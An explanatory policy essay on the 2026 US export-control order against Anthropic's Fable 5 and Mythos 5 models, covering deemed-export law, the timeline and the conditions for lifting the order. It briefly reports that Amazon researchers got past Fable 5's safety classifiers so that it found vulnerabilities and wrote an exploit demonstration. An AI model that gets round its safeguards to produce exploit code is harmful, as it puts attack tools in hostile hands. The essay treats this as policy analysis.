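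The most plausible explanation is that the government no longer trusted the safeguards around Fable 5. Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. If anyone with an account could get past the classifiers, banning particular customers would work only as long as Anthropic could stop them from opening accounts under other names. Rozenshtein (2026) therefore argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce would have to justify a total ban on foreign access as a precaution against inadequate guardrails.

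That reasoning fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to trusted partners.

### A cyber weapon or a borderline case

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the Amazon finding was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official complained that the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

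Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic says the Amazon technique only unblocked the kind of probably harmless request that Fable's classifiers block as a precaution.

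Anthropic chose the tests and had a lot of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and the government has published no results that contradict it. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take that ability away from a foreign intelligence service. A jailbreak that unlocked an ability only Fable 5 had would have been a much better reason for the order.

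Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that "is informed" letters don't require such a review. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, had asked Commerce to provide the technical evaluations behind the order and to say whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. A company that receives a secret order can't easily comply in substance without an answer to the last question.

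### Whether an answer from a model is an export

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, an engineer who hands controlled blueprints to a foreign colleague in Texas has exported them. Someone who sends Fable a question and reads the answer probably has not received the model in the same sense.

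Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control. The weights are the clearest case, but they stay on the provider's servers. A particular answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as an attack tool. The order restricted access to the running model, which is the weakest case. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also observes that hosted models let access to a capability cross the border without the technology itself crossing.

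Commerce could reply that access is enough to copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has complained. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing and compares it with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules explicitly exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make using software a transfer, it is hard to see why it should make using an AI model one.

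Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### What changed before the models came back

The government first relaxed the order for named customers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, written after his department had evaluated "diversion risks". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Two weeks after issuing an order based on nationality, the government accepted a restriction based on the user's employer. A user's employer is much easier to check than their nationality, and is probably a better indicator of the risk.

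| Date in 2026 | Decision | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models | Public, with strong safeguards | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Public again from 1 July | Approved US organisations; more under discussion |

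For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic reported no change to the model, so a stricter safeguard around it was enough to satisfy the government.

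According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three promises by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms are not public, and customers who lost access to the models for 18 days had no say in them.

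These commitments resemble an end-use undertaking, except that the seller signs instead of the buyer. The government has no contact with the millions of people who use Fable. It relies on Anthropic to watch them, and threatens Anthropic if the company fails to.

Other providers have noticed. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a framework is voluntary in name only. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that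 the administration had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether companies may share them with other governments.

### Prison, inspectors and duties on middlemen

Anthropic can usually do no more to a customer than close the account and perhaps sue, but someone who wilfully breaks US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. The threat of prison matters more to a distributor in Texas than to an engineer in Shenzhen who never travels to the United States.

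Officials can also visit a buyer's premises, seize goods and trace payments through banks. An AI provider could do none of this to check whether a recruiter reads the applications an AI has ranked. Export law binds everyone who handles the product, including distributors, freight companies and later owners. If access to a model counted as an export, people who resell Claude through relays would break the law as well as Anthropic's terms, and payment companies or hosting firms might be more willing to stop serving them.

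Despite these powers, smugglers may have supplied around a fifth of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Critics conclude that the chip controls failed. Lawfare points out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. It adds that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The traffic figures reflect price more than ability, since developers often choose the cheapest model that does the job. Nobody knows how far China would have got with unlimited chips, but without the controls it would almost certainly have bought many more than smugglers could bring in.

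Chip controls can be useful even when some chips get past them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for months, so a developer that gets a fifth of what it wants has to train a smaller model or wait longer. Refusing most accounts does not slow a criminal in the same way, because one account may be enough to get a working exploit.
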